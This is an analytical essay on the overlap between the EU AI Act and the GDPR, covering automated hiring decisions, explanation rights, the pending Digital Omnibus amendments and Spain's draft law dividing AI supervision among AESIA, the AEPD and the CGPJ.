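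Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, governs how providers design high-risk systems and does not prohibit fully automated decisions. A vendor could therefore meet Article 14 in full, and the employer could still break Article 22 of the GDPR by sending out automatic rejections. The more a recruiter actually makes the decision, the less likely Article 22 is to apply, and without it the applicant loses her specific right under the GDPR to contest the decision. That makes sense if the purpose is to put a human in charge, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a careful recruiter has rejected because of a misleading score.

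The right to an explanation also differs between the two laws. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

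For a rejected applicant, such an explanation might be that two more years' experience would have put her in the top 30. She can use that, and the vendor does not have to publish its model. But the explanation may leave out a great deal, since a different postcode might have had the same effect.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. It applies to the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly helps people whose cases fall outside Article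 22 of the GDPR. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión call it one of the few rights the Act gives to those affected by AI. It does not include a right to contest the decision. Until the high-risk rules apply, applicants will depend mainly on the GDPR.

Neither law deals well with Piñar Mañas's 2018 example of a company that gradually shapes a user's tastes through what it shows her. A music recommender is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Under the GDPR, the EDPB accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that showing someone particular content may count as a "decision", particularly if the consequences can be serious. A gradual narrowing of taste would be hard to fit within that test, because no single recommendation does much damage. The EDPB comes closer to his concern when it says that platforms should not nudge users towards recommendations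 based on profiling, and should stop collecting data to profile them while the option without profiling is switched on.

### Complementary protection or duplicated work

At a conference in Dublin in 2026, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help an organisation meet some of the GDPR's accountability requirements (Roccia (2026) reported the discussion in *A view from Brussels*). Stephan Geering, a compliance officer at the education technology company Blackboard, replied that the purpose of transparency under the GDPR is to let people exercise their rights, while for AI it can build trust in the technology. On the use of sensitive data to correct bias, he said that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

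Those who want simpler rules emphasise the cost. The Commission presented its wider Digital Omnibus package as a way to cut compliance costs, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers cookie rules and much else, so it does not measure the cost of the overlap between the two laws. The recitals of the AI amendments describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" but do not name the GDPR as a cause.

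The complaint about duplication is fair for paperwork, but weaker for substance. An employer has to tell applicants about its use of their data under the GDPR and about its use of a high-risk system under the AI Act, and one well-written notice could do both. The Digital Omnibus similarly let deployers reuse parts of a DPIA in a FRIA. However, the GDPR does not oblige a vendor to build in human oversight, and the AI Act gives applicants no general right to see their data. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability. In June 2026, Roccia thought a first draft might appear soon and the final version could follow by the end of the year.

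### Changes to the GDPR that are still pending

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as two bills, and only the one on AI has become law. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The other bill would amend the GDPR.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. It also proposed making it easier to develop AI with personal data. Conference slides entitled *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe a new exemption for "residual" special-category data, meaning sensitive data that remain in a dataset although the developer tried to keep them out. This exemption would go well beyond Article 4a, which allows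 the use of sensitive data only to deal with bias. The proposal would also reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They kept the plan to allow sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards, and clarified the legal basis for using personal data in training.

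Critics fault the bill both for weakening data protection and for simplifying the GDPR too little. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that campaign groups see it as a blanket permission for AI training. On the same German news site, Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, wrote that the Council would make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. A European Trade Union Institute study, which Muna Turki summarised in November 2026 on the site's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used such rights, in the form of GDPR access requests, to defend themselves at work. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, instead accuses the Council of retreating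 from simplification.

The institutions can begin negotiating only once the Parliament has its own position, and in October its political groups were still far apart. Until they reach an agreement, the GDPR's rules on personal data, special categories and automated decisions continue to apply to AI.

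## Who supervises AI in Spain

The AEPD already enforces the GDPR in Spain, but no Spanish authority can impose fines under the AI Act until parliament passes a law that names the authorities and defines the offences. The government presented a first draft in March 2025 and promised to use the urgent procedure (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), but it approved the bill for Congress only on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The bill had not passed by August 2026, when the documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados listed it as a matter for the Economy Committee in *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). Germany adopted its own law in July.

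### What the AI Act requires of each state

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. The market surveillance authority checks that AI systems comply with the Act and can order them corrected or withdrawn. The notifying authority approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess certain systems before sale. Both must work independently and impartially, and the state must give them enough money and permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years the state reports to the Commission on whether those resources are adequate.

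Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections. The state must choose a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise them. Otherwise the government, which runs the police and the borders, would be checking itself.

Article 77 lets other bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation on high-risk systems when they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests, but they do not become market surveillance authorities themselves. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the breach did not affect them.

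### The independence of AESIA and the AEPD

Spain created a specialised agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), before the AI Act was finalised. AESIA is based in A Coruña. Its statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023), makes it a state agency with its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy, and attaches it to the ministry in charge of digital policy through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI. Its tasks include inspection and penalties, but also training, advice and the "development and strengthening" of AI systems.

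The AEPD is an independent administrative authority, a different legal category. Its statute makes it fully independent of the government, public administrations and business, and bars its staff from seeking or accepting instructions from anyone. The GDPR requires this independence, and Piñar Mañas noted in 2016 that the regulation strengthened such authorities.

AESIA's position is awkward because the same Secretariat of State promotes AI, drafts the rules on it and contains the directorate that the bill would make the notifying authority. If AESIA investigated a program that its own ministry had bought, the ministry would have a way to influence the agency that it does not have with the AEPD, though this does not prove that a minister would interfere in an inspection.

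The bill, published in the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), promises AESIA full independence, fixed terms for its directors, limited grounds for dismissing them and freedom from instructions. However, the government would only have to start the necessary legislation within six months of the bill's entry into force, with no deadline for finishing it. AESIA would take over supervision of high-risk systems intended to influence voters on the day the reform takes effect, presumably because Article 74(8) requires more independence than the agency has now.

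### How the bill divides the work

The bill spreads market surveillance over many authorities, and the government's reason is that each should know its field.

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | High-risk AI in employment, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services; transparency duties; the bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or school |
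| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Migration and border control; remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation outside policing, justice and elections; the bans on scraping faces to build recognition databases and on inferring traits such as beliefs from biometric data |
| Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ), the governing body of Spain's judges | High-risk AI in policing and the courts; the bans on predicting crime from a person's profile alone and on live facial recognition by police in public places |
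| Banco de España and the securities regulator CNMV | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
| The insurance directorate | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | High-risk AI in most regulated products |

AESIA would also cover anything the bill's list leaves out, until the government names another authority. The list does not mention the new EU ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, so AESIA would cover that ban.

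A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants would answer to AESIA under the AI Act, while the AEPD would supervise the employer's use of applicants' data. A region that used AI to assess claims for a minimum-income benefit would notify AESIA of its fundamental rights impact assessment. The region's own data protection authority would supervise its use of claimants' data, or the AEPD would if the region has no such authority. Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia have their own authorities, which mainly supervise public bodies.

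The regions therefore get a role in AI supervision only through data protection, and most get none. Jove Villares (2025), who studied the first draft, identifies where the authorities' powers are most likely to overlap and examines other ways for the regions to take part. The bill would give the regional authorities seats on a joint committee chaired by AESIA. The committee's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or independent authorities such as the AEPD. Before making a decision that could affect another authority's powers, an authority would have to request a report from that authority, which would have ten working days to reply.

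The bill sets up a single window for complaints at AESIA, which must forward each one to the right authority within ten working days, so people don't have to work out from the table above where to complain. But complainants do not become parties to any penalty proceedings that follow. An earlier draft entitled them to a decision on admissibility within three months and treated silence as a refusal they could appeal. The bill requires the authority to give reasons if it closes the case but sets no deadline. Under the GDPR, complainants can go to court if they hear nothing from the data protection authority for three months.

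### The AEPD's legal opinion

In a legal opinion on that earlier draft, the AEPD (2026) first objected to its budget. The government had put the cost of the law at zero, arguing that authorities short of technical skills could sign agreements with AESIA. The AEPD replied that such agreements would not pay for handling complaints, recording incidents, withdrawing products or warning the public. It estimated it would need €3 million for a new AI division with 31 posts and seven support posts, and another €450,000 for duties added in the later draft. The AEPD has an obvious interest in these figures, but zero is not a serious estimate for a new inspection service. None of the bill's additional or final provisions gives the AEPD more money or staff.

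The AEPD's second objection was to AESIA's power over other authorities. The draft let AESIA adopt measures itself after a serious incident, even where another authority was responsible, and required the others to report to it every year on their resources. The AEPD considered this incompatible with its independence. The government largely gave way. Under the bill, AESIA can propose, promote or coordinate measures after an incident, and the other authorities report to the Commission every two years, with AESIA only forwarding the reports. AESIA may still help other authorities exercise their powers, provided this does not affect their independence.

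The draft had also made the AEPD responsible for AI in policing and for the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition. The AEPD suggested giving these duties to the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office, which already supervise the use of personal data for judicial purposes. The bill gives all of them to the CGPJ. The AEPD's reasoning works well for a program that a court uses, but less well for the police, because much police work never reaches a judge and the AEPD already supervises the data involved.

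### Penalties for public bodies

The bill allows fines on companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. Public bodies would not be fined, but the authority would declare the infringement, reprimand the body and order it to stop or to repair the effects. Spain already treats public bodies this way under the GDPR.

Individual officials could still face disciplinary proceedings, but the bill is weaker here than the draft. The draft required the authority to propose proceedings if it had enough evidence, and the AEPD wanted a closed list of infringements that would count as disciplinary offences. The bill only allows the authority to inform the personnel department. The case for reprimands is reasonable, because a fine on a ministry would only move public money around, but reprimands will work only if someone inside the organisation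 has a reason to care about them.

The bill would also keep secret the AI systems that the tax agency uses against fraud, both from taxpayers and from "bodies outside the application of taxes". AEDAF, an association of tax advisers, objects in *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026) that this could put the algorithms beyond the reach of the AEPD, AESIA and the courts. Its members' clients would gain from knowing how the agency selects them, but the bill's wording supports AEDAF's reading. A Spanish statute cannot remove powers that EU law gives to a supervisor, so the more likely result is a long dispute over access.

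### A facial-recognition system used by the police

Suppose the bill has passed in its present form, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, and the national police want to find a robbery suspect in a week of recordings from a railway station. They use a program they have bought to compare every face in the recordings with the suspect's photograph.

A judge or another competent authority would have to authorise the search no later than 48 hours after the police started it. The CGPJ would be the market surveillance authority. It could inspect the program, demand its documentation and order the police to stop using it. If the program had needed an outside assessment before it went into service, the CGPJ would also have done it, so it might later have to find fault with a system it had approved.

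The AEPD would examine the same search under Organic Law 7/2021, Spain's law on personal data in policing and criminal justice. It could ask whether the police had a lawful reason to process the faces of thousands of passengers, and how long they kept the results. If the Catalan police ran the search, the Catalan data protection authority would examine it instead. Once a court was using the images as evidence, the CGPJ would also supervise the data.

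AESIA would have no power over the search itself. If a passenger complained to AESIA, it would forward her complaint to the CGPJ, and she would have to complain separately to the AEPD about her data. If the police had skipped the authorisation, the bill would treat this as a minor infringement, with a fine of up to €500,000. The fine would have little effect, because public bodies carry out such searches and they cannot be fined.

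Small changes to the facts would change which authorities are involved. If the supplier had built a database of faces by scraping photographs from the internet, the AEPD would enforce the AI Act's ban on that practice. The AEPD would also be the market surveillance authority if border guards used the program to identify migrants, or if a shopping centre used it to look for known shoplifters.

The AI Act bans the police from using live identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, a state must first pass detailed rules on who may authorise it and for which crimes. The AEPD pointed out that the draft punished police for acting without authorisation, though Spain had no rules yet for authorising them. It asked the government either to add those rules or to drop the offences. The bill does not set up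 an authorisation procedure. Unless another Spanish law does so, the police may not use live identification.

### A specialised agency or the data protection authorities

The government presents AESIA as an "arbiter" among supervisors who already know their sectors (La Moncloa, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, 2026). The Banco de España already examines how banks lend, so training a second inspectorate in credit risk would make little sense. There is also a good case for a specialised agency where no sector supervisor exists, because testing whether a model is accurate and secure is engineering work, and some dangerous systems process no personal data. AESIA would also run Spain's regulatory sandbox, giving companies that are developing a system an obvious place to ask questions.

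Data protection authorities are better placed to supervise systems that make judgements about people. A program that ranks applicants or assesses benefit claims nearly always uses personal data, so the AEPD will have to examine it whatever AESIA does. If the AEPD held both powers, one inspector could check the data, the bias tests and the human oversight together, and the applicant would need to complain only once. The AEPD is also used to investigating ministries. The main reason for caution is that the AEPD, in an opinion to the government, said it could not take on even its share of the new work with its present resources.

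AESIA and the AEPD can both hire experts, though they would be competing for the same engineers. Making AESIA independent later is harder, because the ministry has to give up control of an agency it created. AESIA's promised reform is therefore more urgent than the exact division of tasks, particularly as AESIA would supervise AI in public employment, education and benefits, where the state is often the deployer. Ireland's bill of June 2026 would make its new AI office an independent statutory body from the start.
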